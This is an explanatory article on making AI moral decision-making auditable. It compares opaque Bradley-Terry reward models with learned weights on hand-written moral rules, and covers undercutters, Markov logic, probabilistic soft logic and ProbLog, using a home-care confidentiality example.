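# Learning Auditable Moral Rule Weights with Differentiable Logic

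## Moral rule weights, opaque preference models and what an audit asks

Machine ethics studies how to build machines that act in ethically acceptable ways. Any such machine needs a standard for comparing actions, and the AI systems now in wide use mostly learn theirs from human judgements. People compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to give the preferred output the higher score. The model returns a single number, without showing which considerations produced it.

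Another design keeps the moral considerations visible. Its builders write moral rules in symbols, such as "if silence risks serious harm, that favours telling the doctor", and use human judgements to learn a rule weight, the number that sets how much each rule counts. Differentiable logic learners are systems that compute with rules in a form that can be adjusted by gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections that also trains neural networks. A hospital ethics committee could read three rules and their weights in a minute, but it could not read a reward model's billions of parameters, partly because there are so many.

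### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each item i has a hidden strength p_i, a positive number, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Writing each strength as e raised to a score r_i gives an equivalent form,

P(i over j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

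Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 0.73 and a lead of two points about 0.88.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the formula to machine behaviour. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, and the researchers fitted a reward function whose total over each clip predicted the choices. They also allowed for a constant rate of human error, since a tired rater can misjudge even an obvious pair. For language models, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard recipe. An engineer takes a language model and adds a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into one number. For a prompt x with a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, training then minimises

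loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ).

If the two answers score the same, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points, and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss.

This amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. Because only differences enter the formula, adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, and a score of seven means nothing on its own. The same work recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to.

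### Why the parameters do not reveal the values

*reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing reward models, describes the last step of such a model as a linear function that multiplies each coordinate of the internal state by a fixed number and adds the results. It is hard to read the model's values from those fixed numbers because there are thousands of coordinates, all unnamed, and each is the product of many layers of computation. The paper suggests that reward models should in some respects be easier to explain than text generators because they have only one output number to account for. It also reports that mechanistic explanations of reward models are still rare.

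Even if every coordinate had a name, the comparisons would seldom show which ones drove a choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The student probably liked the small classes, but Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet, and the standard Bradley-Terry model treats both differences as equally plausible causes if both are among its inputs. In the paper's experiment on moral dilemmas, each participant made 20 binary choices, too few to determine a coefficient for each of the 4,096 numbers the text encoder used to describe an option. When the researchers confined the fit to ten named dimensions, such as privacy and adherence to tradition, accuracy on unseen choices was 8.1 percentage points higher than when they used ten random directions.

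A reward model fills the gap from its training data and from the pretrained model it is built on. If most of the preferred answers in a dataset happen to be polite or detailed, training may raise the value of politeness and detail even where they are irrelevant. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) attributes this failure to fitting one score across the whole dataset. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one on top of Google's Gemma and the other on top of Meta's Llama. When the two models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". The pattern held across ten leading reward models,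 and it reappeared when the researchers trained their own with identical data and settings. Part of what a reward model values therefore comes from pretraining and not from human comparisons.

Christian and colleagues found this by probing outputs, scoring every word fragment in the models' vocabularies. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also probes outputs. It rewrites answers, measures how the score changes, and trains a second model to describe in plain language what the reward model responds to. These descriptions can expose a bias, and He and colleagues use them to build corrective training data. But an auditor would also have to check the descriptions, because they are one model's account of another.

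### Hand-written rules, learned judgements and hybrids

Researchers in machine ethics faced a version of this problem long before large language models. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid strategies, a division that remains in use. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) used it to sort 48 systems.

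In a top-down system, people write the moral knowledge by hand and the machine applies it. Anyone who knows the notation can follow a decision from start to finish. But the designers must foresee every way in which context could matter, as Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit explain in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024). A bottom-up system learns from labelled cases or choices, so its designers don't have to anticipate every context, but they can't be sure what it has learned. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that it may pick up the wrong rules or fail on cases unlike its training data. Reward models are bottom-up systems.

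In hybrid systems, people specify some of the structure and the system learns the rest. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) describe two early examples in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*: MedEthEx, which advises on medical dilemmas, and EthEl, which reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. Both give each duty a weight, add up how well each possible action satisfies the weighted duties, and choose the action with the largest total. According to *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), existing program verification methods can be applied to a hybrid that learns explicit rules, whereas a purely learned system is subject to all the usual difficulties of verifying machine learning.

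The Bradley-Terry formula also works in a hybrid, so it is not what makes reward models opaque. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 289 people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age (30 or 70), past drinking (rare or heavy) and whether they had skin cancer in remission. Every participant judged all 28 possible pairs of the eight profiles. In one version of the analysis, a patient's score was a weighted sum of the three attributes plus an error term, so each learned weight belonged to a named attribute.

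Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, observe that training on internet text followed by human feedback has achieved much of what both older camps thought would require coded theory or a new kind of moral learning. In their tests on 100 dilemmas, three leading models listed 84 to 89 per cent of the considerations that human experts had listed. This is strong evidence that language models can identify what is morally relevant in a case. It weakens the argument that rule weights are needed for competence, but not the argument that they are needed for inspection, because a model's list of the right considerations may not show how much each one affected its decision.

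### A home-care assistant with a secret

Suppose an AI assistant talks with patients at home between visits. A patient mentions that she has stopped taking her heart medicine and asks the assistant not to tell her doctor. The assistant agrees. Should it tell the doctor anyway?

A small rule-based model of the decision needs three predicates. A predicate is a named yes-or-no property or relation that rules refer to. Here they are Harm (silence risks serious harm), Promise (the assistant promised silence) and Consent (the patient has since agreed to disclosure). In logic programming a rule has a body, which lists conditions, and a head, which gives the conclusion that follows when the conditions hold. The model has three rules:

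- Harm → Tell, with weight w_H
- Consent → Tell, with weight w_C
- Promise → Keep silent, with weight w_P

If these were strict rules, a dangerous secret under a promise would yield both "tell" and "keep silent", a contradiction. Weights turn the contradiction into a contest. In the simplest arrangement each action's score is the sum of the weights in its favour, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives

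P(Tell) = σ( w_H·Harm + w_C·Consent − w_P·Promise ),

where a predicate counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. For the patient with the heart medicine, who has not consented, this reduces to σ(w_H − w_P), and everything turns on which of the two weights is larger. Other learners attach a different meaning to a weight, so the formula is one reading among several.

The arrangement resembles what Alcaraz and colleagues call the weighing reasons model, which many moral philosophers accept for reasons unrelated to computers. In this model, an action is obligatory if the facts in its favor outweigh the facts against it, forbidden if the facts against it weigh more, and optional if the two sides balance. In one of Alcaraz and colleagues' examples, which also involves breaking a promise, you have promised not to touch a cake that a starving child could eat.

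Real conversations rarely make it clear whether Harm is true. The extractor, often a language model, decides which predicates hold in a case, and it may return 0.7 for Harm instead of true or false. Such a number, between 0 and 1, is called a soft truth value. Soft values also help with training. Under strict logic, a small change to a parameter usually leaves the answer unchanged, but flips it at some threshold, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. With soft values, arithmetic replaces the logical connectives. "Not Harm" becomes 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and one common version of "and" multiplies the values, so Harm at 0.7 and Consent at 0.5 give 0.35. It can be unclear what the 0.7 means. It might be a 70 per cent chance of grave harm, or the certainty of a fairly serious one.

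A neuro-symbolic model combines a neural network that supplies predicates with a symbolic part that reasons over them. The three rule weights are easy to read, but much of the opacity has moved into the neural network that extracts the predicates.

### Four questions for an auditor

People can approve of a readable description whether or not it is accurate. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed participants plain-language profiles of their own preferences. In one condition of the film version of the study, people clearly preferred the profile that incorporated their feedback on the model's inferences, although the feedback had not improved accuracy on unseen choices. On moral dilemmas, the same kind of feedback did improve accuracy, by 4.5 percentage points. An auditor therefore learns little from finding w_H, w_C and w_P sensible, and still needs to check whether the data determine the weights,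 whether the predicates measure what they are named for, whether the weights hold in new conditions, and whether they match the intended norms.

Suppose that in every training case the assistant asked for consent when there was danger and not otherwise, and that the patient always agreed. Harm and Consent are then true together or false together, so the judgements can fix only the sum of their weights. Weights of 3 for Harm and 0 for Consent fit exactly as well as 0 and 3. But if the promise has a weight of 2, the first pair favours telling the doctor about an endangered patient who has refused consent, and the second favours silence. A printed list of weights would show only one of these pairs, and a reader could not tell from it that the other fits equally well. A weight is identifiable when the data and the model together fix it, up to harmless differences. *What Does Preference Learning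 Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) summarises theorems showing that standard fitting of the Bradley-Terry model recovers the true parameters when the data follow the model. Moral judgements may not follow it, for instance if people think that consent cancels the promise instead of outweighing it.

Even a well-determined number is easy to misread. In the kidney study, the top-ranked profile scored 1 and the runner-up 0.236, which means that about four in five people would choose the first patient over the second. Freedman and colleagues caution that the scores do not make saving the first patient more than four times as important.

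Nothing in the arithmetic ensures that the predicate named "Harm" detects harm. An extractor might mark Harm as true whenever a patient sounds distressed. If distress and danger usually coincide in the training cases, the decisions will usually be right, the weight on Harm will be high, and the list of weights will look excellent. But that weight reflects distress, and the extractor will miss a calm patient in mortal danger. Correct answers that depend on predicates with the wrong meaning are called reasoning shortcuts.

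A model that was sound where it was built can fail under distribution shift, a difference between the cases it was trained on and those it handles in use. The assistant might move from patients who live alone to households where a daughter and two doctors are also involved, or its operator might replace the language model inside the extractor. The findings of Christian and colleagues on Gemma and Llama are a reason to treat such a replacement as a real change, even when the training data stay the same. Philosophers also disagree about whether moral weights should stay constant. Alcaraz and colleagues explain that for a strict atomist a reason weighs the same everywhere, while for a strict holist the same fact can favour an act in one setting and count against it in another. They take a middle view, on which each reason has a default weight that other facts can raise, lower or cancel. On that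 view a changed weight is sometimes an error and sometimes the right response, and an auditor cannot determine which from the list of weights.

Weights that pass all these checks could still be the wrong ones to use. They summarise the judgements of whoever supplied the training data, which may differ from the intended norm, the standard that the people responsible for the system meant it to follow. Online volunteers might break a patient's confidence far more readily than a medical council would allow. Freedman and colleagues recruited their participants through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and they advise against using the resulting weights in a real exchange without involving doctors, patients and policy-makers. There is also no neutral set of correct answers to check the weights against. Tolmeijer and colleagues contrast ethics with image recognition, where there is a fact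 about whether a picture shows a giraffe. In ethics, people dispute whether such facts exist and how to find them. The auditor of the home-care assistant therefore needs a written confidentiality standard, from someone with the authority to set it, before judging whether the weight on Promise is too high or too low.

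## Choosing the moral terms and the ways rules combine

A designer chose the three predicates in the home-care model, and another designer might have chosen others, such as whether the patient understands the danger or whether the doctor already knows. Training cannot make up for a missing predicate, because gradient descent only adjusts the weights of rules that people have already written. The designer also has to decide how the rules combine. Reasons may add up, as in the formula for P(Tell), or some facts may change how much other facts count.

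### Building a vocabulary from cases

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that builds its list of terms in dialogue with ethicists. The ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, names the features that matter, gives each action a positive or negative whole number for each feature, and states which action is better. The program turns each feature into a duty to maximise or minimise it. In one of its domains, assisted driving, the question is whether the car should take control. In one case, a driver drifts in and out of the lane on an empty road. Taking control scores +1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, and leaving the driver alone scores the reverse. The ethicist prefers taking control, so GenEth subtracts the other action's scores from those for taking control and stores the results, +2 for staying in lane and −2 for autonomy.

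GenEth learns a principle from such cases by inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules covering every positive example and no negative one. The negative examples are the same cases with the two actions swapped. A principle is a set of alternative clauses, each of which sets minimum differences between the two actions. The search starts from a principle that accepts everything, raises the minimums until it accepts no negative case, and adds a new clause whenever a positive case is no longer covered. GenEth learned five clauses from six driving cases. One of them favours an action that does better at keeping to the speed limit, provided it is at most one point worse at preventing imminent harm, which allows an exception for a driver rushing a passenger to hospital.

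When two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth flags a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a new feature, or a finer degree of an existing one, to separate them. Suppose an ethicist judges two patients who both have a dangerous secret and a promise of silence, and says "tell" for one and "keep silent" for the other. The ethicist might find that the cases differ in Consent. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same two judgements would give a probability of one half without flagging the conflict. The drawback of GenEth's approach, as Alcaraz and colleagues point out, is that somebody must remove every inconsistency from the data before inductive logic programming can run on it.

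To test the principles, Anderson and Anderson put 28 questions from four domains to five ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were training cases. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent.

GenEth uses thresholds where the home-care model uses weights. Anderson and Anderson write that their earlier work on *MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) proved formally that linear weights on duties cannot capture how duties interact. Their six driving cases do not illustrate this, because a weight of 2 for staying in lane and for preventing harm, and of 1 for the other three duties, puts the preferred action ahead in all of them. The two representations can give different results on new cases. For example,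 an action might keep the car in its lane (+2) but gravely harm a person (−4). The weighted sum is 4 − 8 = −4, so the action loses. The learned principle accepts the action under its clause about lanes and accepts the opposite action under its clause about harm, which amounts to a tie. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases do not cover the whole domain, and the six cases also do not settle whether the rule should use weights or thresholds.

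Sometimes the designer fixes the vocabulary before the system learns from any cases. Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, describe Hal, a care-home robot that learns rules from a human teacher's verdicts. A resident asks Hal to fetch her some insulin that belongs to another resident. Hal learns that taking it is unethical unless the owner is known not to be diabetic. Apart from the person and the time, the designer's declarations allowed the rule to mention only whether the owner was known to be non-diabetic. The rule could not include the owner's consent, so it does not classify taking insulin from a non-diabetic resident who has refused as unethical.

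A broader list can have the same gap. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) lists seven duties, including honouring commitments and respecting autonomy, for an eldercare robot whose actions include reminding, warning and notifying. In one situation, warning scores −1 on autonomy and notifying scores −2. A promise to stay silent would fit under commitments, but consent has no separate entry, so a designer would probably include it in the autonomy score for notifying. Someone reading the finished principle could not then see that consent had changed the decision.

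### Exceptions as "unless" conditions

Once Consent is in the vocabulary, the designer has to give it a role. *Learning and Reasoning about Norms using Neural-Symbolic Systems* (Boella, Colombo Tosatto et al., 2012) introduced N-CILP, which ranks conflicting rules and adds an "unless" condition to the weaker one. Permissions automatically outrank the prohibitions they contradict. Given "if Promise, telling is forbidden" and "if Consent, telling is permitted", N-CILP rewrites the first as "if Promise and not Consent, telling is forbidden" and drops the second, so Consent's only effect is to lift the ban.

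The program then turns the rules into a neural network, with an input neuron for each condition, a hidden neuron for each rule and an output neuron for each obligation. Ordinary conditions have positive connections to a rule's neuron, and "unless" conditions have negative ones. The result is a standard network that can be trained further using gradients from backpropagation, so N-CILP is an early differentiable logic learner.

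Boella and colleagues tested N-CILP on 29 rules for robot football. A network that started with 20 of the rules and had to learn the other nine got every output right in 5.38 per cent of test cases, barely better than the 5.13 per cent for an ordinary network of the same size. The figure rose to 91.18 per cent only when the researchers had written in nearly all the rules beforehand. N-CILP did better at learning missing priorities from examples. In three tests on duties that apply once another duty has failed, such as softening a collision that the robot can no longer avoid, it handled 95, 93 and 87 per cent of cases correctly. But training moves the connection weights away from the values that encoded the rules, and Boella and colleagues left extracting rules from the trained network to future work, so an auditor could read the rules it started with but not those it had after training.

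*Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017), a later defence of the approach, argues that a probabilistic model has to list its propositions at the outset and assume that the relations between them stay constant, whereas norms keep acquiring exceptions. This is a fair argument for representing exceptions explicitly. It is a weaker argument for an open vocabulary, since N-CILP's input neurons also come from rules that people wrote in advance.

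A ranking suits consent better than danger. If Harm outranks Promise, the rule becomes "if Promise and not Harm", and any harm above the threshold cancels every promise. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a more flexible scheme by the philosopher John Horty, in which further reasons can set the priorities, so the order changes with context. Even then, as Alcaraz and colleagues object, an ordering offers no natural way to add reasons up, so it cannot easily express that two modest reasons together outweigh a stronger one.

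### Reasons, modifiers and undercutters

The model of Alcaraz and colleagues uses both sums and exceptions. A reason is a fact that counts for or against an option, with a default weight of zero or more. Other facts don't count for or against an option themselves, but affect the reasons that do. An amplifier increases a reason's weight, an attenuator reduces it, and an undercutter cancels it. These also have default weights, and other facts can amplify, attenuate or undercut them. The calculation starts with the facts that no other fact affects and works forward to the reasons.

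Let w be a reason's default weight. Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the final weights of its amplifiers, with total A, and b₁, b₂ and so on be those of its attenuators, with total B. Let u be 0 if any undercutter of the reason has a positive final weight, and 1 otherwise. Alcaraz and colleagues propose four formulas for the reason's final weight. The last two columns show the results for a reason with a default weight of 3.

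| Formula | Final weight | Two amplifiers of 1 | Amplifier of 2, attenuator of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | u · max(0, w + A − B) | 5 | 4 |
| Multiplicative | u · w · (1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)… / (1 + b₁)(1 + b₂)… | 12 | 4.5 |
| First mixed | u · w · (1 + A) / (1 + B) | 9 | 4.5 |
| Second mixed | u · w · (1 + A − B) if A ≥ B, otherwise u · w / (1 + B − A) | 9 | 6 |

Each option's score is the sum of the final weights for it minus the sum of those against it. The options with the highest score are permissible. If there is only one, it is required, and all the others are forbidden.

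In their worked example, you have promised your mother that you will eat a piece of cake, and your hungry niece is sitting beside you. The promise (2) and your pleasure (2) favour eating it. Your niece's hunger (3) and her pleasure (2) favour giving it to her, but the fact that she stole a toy today (3) counts against that. Eating wins 4 to 2. If your niece regrets the theft (an attenuator of 2) and your mother releases you from the promise, the theft falls from 3 to 1 under all four formulas, the promise falls to 0, and giving the cake away wins 4 to 2. Either fact alone would produce a tie.

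The release has a default weight of 3 in the example, but any positive weight would work, because an undercutter cancels the whole reason however small its own weight is. Unless something else attenuates the release, a learner could assign it a weight of 0.1 or 5 without changing any verdict, so the weight is not a reliable measure of the release's importance.

### Why consent should cancel the promise

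The home-care formula in its first form treats Consent as one more reason to tell. With undercutting it becomes

P(Tell) = σ( w_H·Harm − w_P·Promise·(1 − Consent) ).

If the patient has agreed to disclosure, the promise contributes nothing. If she has not, it counts in full.

If w_H is 1, w_P is 3, and Consent has a weight of 3 in the additive version, the two formulas return the same probability for every combination of Harm and Consent whenever a promise is present. They therefore fit any training set made up entirely of broken or kept promises equally well, however large it is.

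The two models give different results in other cases. Suppose the assistant promised nothing, the patient has mentioned a dull weekend, and she doesn't mind if the doctor hears about it. The additive model gives a 95 per cent probability of telling the doctor. The undercutting model gives 50 per cent, because there is no reason to tell or to stay silent. Or suppose the promise was unusually solemn and counts for 5 instead of 3, the silence is dangerous, and the patient has since released the assistant from the promise. The additive model now makes silence more likely, with a 27 per cent probability of telling, so the assistant would keep the secret even though the patient no longer wants it kept. The undercutting model still gives 73 per cent.

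Both errors come from treating permission as a reason. A release removes the assistant's reason for silence but doesn't give it a reason to speak. A patient who says "please tell her" is doing more than consenting, so a careful designer would give that request its own predicate and weight. If the patient consented only because her daughter was standing over her, that pressure should undercut the consent and restore the promise's force. Alcaraz and colleagues' model can express this because its undercutters can themselves be undercut. GenEth, which Alcaraz and colleagues call flat because all its features are of one type, cannot express it directly.

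In Alcaraz and colleagues' model, the undercutter cancels a promise entirely or not at all. The new formula differs only in allowing partial cancellation, so a soft truth value of 0.5 for Consent halves the promise. This gives gradient descent a slope to follow, but it also means that ambiguous agreement can release the assistant from half its promise. A confidentiality standard might well treat anything short of clear consent as no consent.

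Researchers rarely test for cancellation. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), a paper on logical reasoning by language models, includes a separate category for undercuts in its test set, with three cases. Twelve other cases in the set have only one relevant reason.

### How far accuracy vouches for the weights

Alcaraz and colleagues estimate default weights with a genetic algorithm. It keeps ten candidate lists of weights, each weight between 0 and 5, and scores each list by how many training cases it gets right. In each of 100 generations, it keeps the high-scoring lists, replaces some of the rest by swapping segments between pairs of lists, and makes random changes. Because the algorithm does not use gradients, it can work directly with the number of correct verdicts, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

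The researchers tested the learner on synthetic cases. They generated a large random graph of considerations with known weights, took random parts of it as cases with five options each, and worked out the permissible options with one of the four formulas. They gave the learner the graph and the verdicts but not the weights, trained it on 200 cases, and tested it on another 300. It got roughly 90 per cent of the new cases right with 50 considerations, and well above 80 per cent with 100.

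The follow-up experiments matter more for an auditor. In one, the learner used a different formula from the one that generated the data, and it scored between 92.7 and 95.7 per cent, against 90.3 to 94.7 per cent with the correct formula. Alcaraz and colleagues call this good news for anyone who has to choose a formula. That is true for prediction, but it also means that high accuracy gives almost no evidence that a learner has the right account of how amplifiers and attenuators work. A weight of 2 on an amplifier adds two points under the additive formula and triples the strength of the reason under the multiplicative one, so the same weight can represent quite different moral claims.

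In another experiment, they replaced the correct answer with a random one in up to 40 per cent of the training cases. Accuracy hardly changed, remaining between 90.6 and 94.7 per cent at the highest noise level. Random errors largely cancel out because they scatter over many options, but human errors often lean one way. For example, if raters tend to prefer silence because disclosure feels rude, the weight on Promise will reflect that bias, and testing with random noise does not show whether the method can withstand it.

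Surprised by this robustness, the researchers skipped the learning and set every weight to 2.5. Accuracy was still 62.0 per cent with the additive formula and 69.1 to 72.6 per cent with the others. Much of the performance therefore comes from the graph, which records what counts for and against what. Alcaraz and colleagues say that learning the weights adds 30 to 40 percentage points, but the scores they report show a difference of 22 to 28.

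The home-care model shows why constant weights do so well. With all three weights equal, the original additive formula settles five of the eight possible combinations of Harm, Consent and Promise. Of the other three, one contains no reasons and two are ties, Harm against Promise and Consent against Promise. A learner that got the order of w_H and w_P wrong might fail only in cases where an unreleased promise covers a dangerous secret. If such cases are rare in the test set, the mistake will barely lower accuracy, although it concerns the question the ethics committee wanted answered.

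The right baseline for an accuracy figure is the score with constant weights on the same cases, and the most informative test cases are those that constant weights leave tied or get wrong. Alcaraz and colleagues generated the true weights for the synthetic tests, so the most direct check would have been to compare the learned weights with them, but they report only the accuracy of verdicts. The learner also always had the correct graph. In practice experts would supply the graph, and the experiments don't show what happens to the weights when the experts leave out an undercutter.

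### When a reason changes with its context

Strict holists think context can even reverse a reason, so they have cause to doubt any fixed list of weights. Particularists go further and believe, in Alcaraz and colleagues' summary, that there are no moral principles or that principles play only a marginal part. For example, the assistant's promise to a patient is normally a reason for silence. But if a relative asks the assistant to promise not to mention the patient's bruises, the request is a warning sign and may count in favour of telling someone.

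Modifiers answer part of this objection. They let a promise count for more when a frightened patient depends on it and for less when the assistant gave it carelessly, while the default weight stays unchanged and open to inspection. But an attenuator cannot turn a reason for silence into a reason for telling, because the additive formula stops at zero and the other three only rescale. To handle the case of the bruises, the designer has to undercut the promise and add a new predicate, "someone sought silence to conceal harm", with a weight in favour of telling.

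A particularist can reply that such additions never end. The number of possible modifiers partly supports this. Among 50 predicates there are 2,450 ordered pairs in which one might modify the other, far too many to learn from 200 training cases, so people have to decide which modifiers to include. The model is then limited by their foresight, as top-down systems are, though on a smaller scale. Still, people can challenge a written modifier in a way that they can't challenge an intuition about a particular case. If experts keep finding pairs of cases that match on every listed term but deserve different verdicts, as in GenEth's contradictions, the particularist has the stronger argument in that domain.

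### Whether language models add up moral considerations

Designers increasingly use language models to label cases, so it matters whether the models' moral judgements are additive. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten leading models which of two people was morally better. In the first round, each person was described by one act. The researchers used the models' choices to give each act an Elo rating, a score devised for ranking chess players. In the second round, each person was described by two acts. The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73 per cent of the variance in the ratings of the people they described.

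Zhang and colleagues warn that almost any rule in which every act counts would fit about as well as a sum, so they compared profiles with nearly equal totals. A person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong ranked above a person with two minor virtues in all ten models, by 35 Elo points on average. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means winning about 55 per cent of comparisons, a small but consistent effect. An additive model fitted to these judgements would undervalue heroic acts, and the error would not be visible in its weights.

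There is some evidence of a similar pattern inside a model. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) looked for directions in a model's internal state that correspond to single moral concerns, such as care or fairness, and measured how much a dilemma's direction lies in the plane defined by its two conflicting concerns. The average score was 0.118, compared with 0.044 for planes of unrelated concerns, so the two concerns are detectable in the dilemma's direction but account for little of it.

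Neither study tested cancellation. Both acts in Zhang and colleagues' profiles always count for something, whereas a release is supposed to make a promise count for nothing. Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of 25 people. When one profile had a much higher total, the people sided with the models in 91 per cent of choices. When the totals were nearly equal and only the extremity differed, agreement fell to 62 per cent. In those cases all ten models favoured the same profile each time, but any two participants agreed with each other about as often as chance would predict. This gives a designer reason to be careful about who supplies the labels, because a rule-based system trained on labels from language models would learn to favour one answer on a question that divides people.

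## Choosing a learner and knowing what its weights mean

The designer of the home-care model must next choose a differentiable logic learner to fit the weights, and learners differ in what their weights mean. A 0.8 beside "Harm → Tell" could be the rule's contribution to a score, the probability that the rule takes effect, the importance of one condition inside the rule, or the degree to which training favoured this rule over others on a list. An auditor who mistakes one of these for another will misdescribe the model even if every number is correct.

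### Weights in a log-linear score

Markov logic attaches one weight to each rule and uses the weights to compute how probable each complete description of a case is. A complete description gives every predicate the value true or false. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks*, start from the standard formula,

P(x) = (1/Z) · exp( w₁·n₁(x) + w₂·n₂(x) + … ),

where n₁(x) is the number of instances of rule 1 that hold in description x, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Every instance adds its weight again, so a rule about relatives can have more influence in a large household than in a small one.

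An if-then rule fails only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. Take the patient with a dangerous secret, a promise and no consent. Telling the doctor satisfies Harm → Tell and breaks Promise → Keep silent, and silence does the reverse. Consent → Tell holds either way, because its condition is false, so it cancels out. That leaves

P(Tell) = e^(w_H) / ( e^(w_H) + e^(w_P) ) = σ(w_H − w_P).

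The same calculation for the other combinations gives the original additive formula. The home-care model was therefore already a small Markov logic model, in which the predicates are known and only the decision is uncertain. Changing the promise rule to "Promise and not Consent → Keep silent" produces the undercutting formula, so Markov logic can represent release from a promise with an ordinary rule.

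The gradient of the log-probability for each weight is the number of instances of the rule that held in the judged case minus the number expected under the model. With w_H = 1 and w_P = 2, the model gives telling a probability of 0.27. If the human judge says "tell", the gradient is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 for w_H and 0 − 0.73 = −0.73 for w_P. Training therefore raises the weight on Harm and lowers the weight on Promise, in smaller steps as the prediction improves.

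An auditor can say that, if the other predicates stay the same, Harm being true multiplies the odds of telling by e^(w_H), which is about 7.4 for a weight of 2. With that weight, the model's probability of telling is 0.88 when harm is the only consideration, but 0.73 when a promise with a weight of 1 opposes it, so it would be wrong to say that the rule holds 88 per cent of the time.

In Markov logic, an if-then rule also supports inference backwards, from the conclusion to the condition, and this matters for moral rules. Consider a model that contains only the rule Harm → Tell, with a weight of 2. The rule lowers the probability of Harm from 50 per cent to 36 per cent. If the assistant is known to have stayed silent, the probability drops to 12 per cent. The model is then using a rule about what the assistant should do to infer whether the patient is in danger. The designer can prevent this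 by treating the extractor's predicates as fixed inputs and using the rules to determine only the decision.

Probabilistic soft logic keeps the weighted rules but gives every predicate, including the decision, a truth value between 0 and 1. *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (Bach, Broecheler and colleagues, 2015) measures how far each rule is from being satisfied. For Harm → Tell, this distance is max(0, Harm − Tell), which is zero when Tell is at least as true as Harm. The penalty for a rule is its weight times its distance, and the model chooses the truth values with the lowest total penalty.

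Suppose Harm and Promise are both 1, Consent is 0, w_H is 3 and w_P is 2. If t is the truth value of Tell, the total penalty is 3(1 − t) + 2t, which is lowest at t = 1. The heavier rule alone determines the answer, as it would with weights of 2.01 and 2. Bach and colleagues call this "winner take all" and offer squared distances as an alternative, which makes the penalty 3(1 − t)² + 2t². This is lowest at t = 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6. A Markov logic model with the same weights gives telling a probability of 0.73. If the designer doubles both weights, the two soft-logic answers stay at 1 and 0.6, while the Markov logic answer rises to 0.88.

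In probabilistic soft logic, then, the weights are accurately described by a comparison: breaking the harm rule adds one and a half times the penalty of breaking the promise rule by the same amount. The auditor also has to check whether the model uses linear or squared distances. With linear distances, several answers can tie for the lowest penalty, as Bach and colleagues show with two mutually exclusive options that have support of 0.9 and 0.6. Every split that gives the better-supported option between 0.4 and 0.9 has the same total penalty, so the model may return 0.4 for the option with more evidence. Squared distances give that option 0.65.

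During training, a rule's weight goes up if the human judgements satisfy the rule better than the model's own answers do. The main advantage of probabilistic soft logic is speed on large problems, because minimising the weighted rule violations is a convex optimisation, whereas finding the most probable description in Markov logic is NP-hard. This advantage disappears for one decision about one patient with the predicates fixed, because there are only two options to compare. Both systems also accept rules with infinite weight, which the model may never break. A statute that requires disclosure should have infinite weight rather than a learned one.

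### Probabilities on facts and rules

ProbLog is a programming language in which the number beside a fact or rule is a probability. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) explain it with a burglar alarm in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*. A burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, and either one sets off the alarm. Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5 and calls if she hears it. Each fact is an independent chance event. To find the probability that Mary calls, ProbLog applies the rules to every combination of facts and adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which she calls. The total is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.14.

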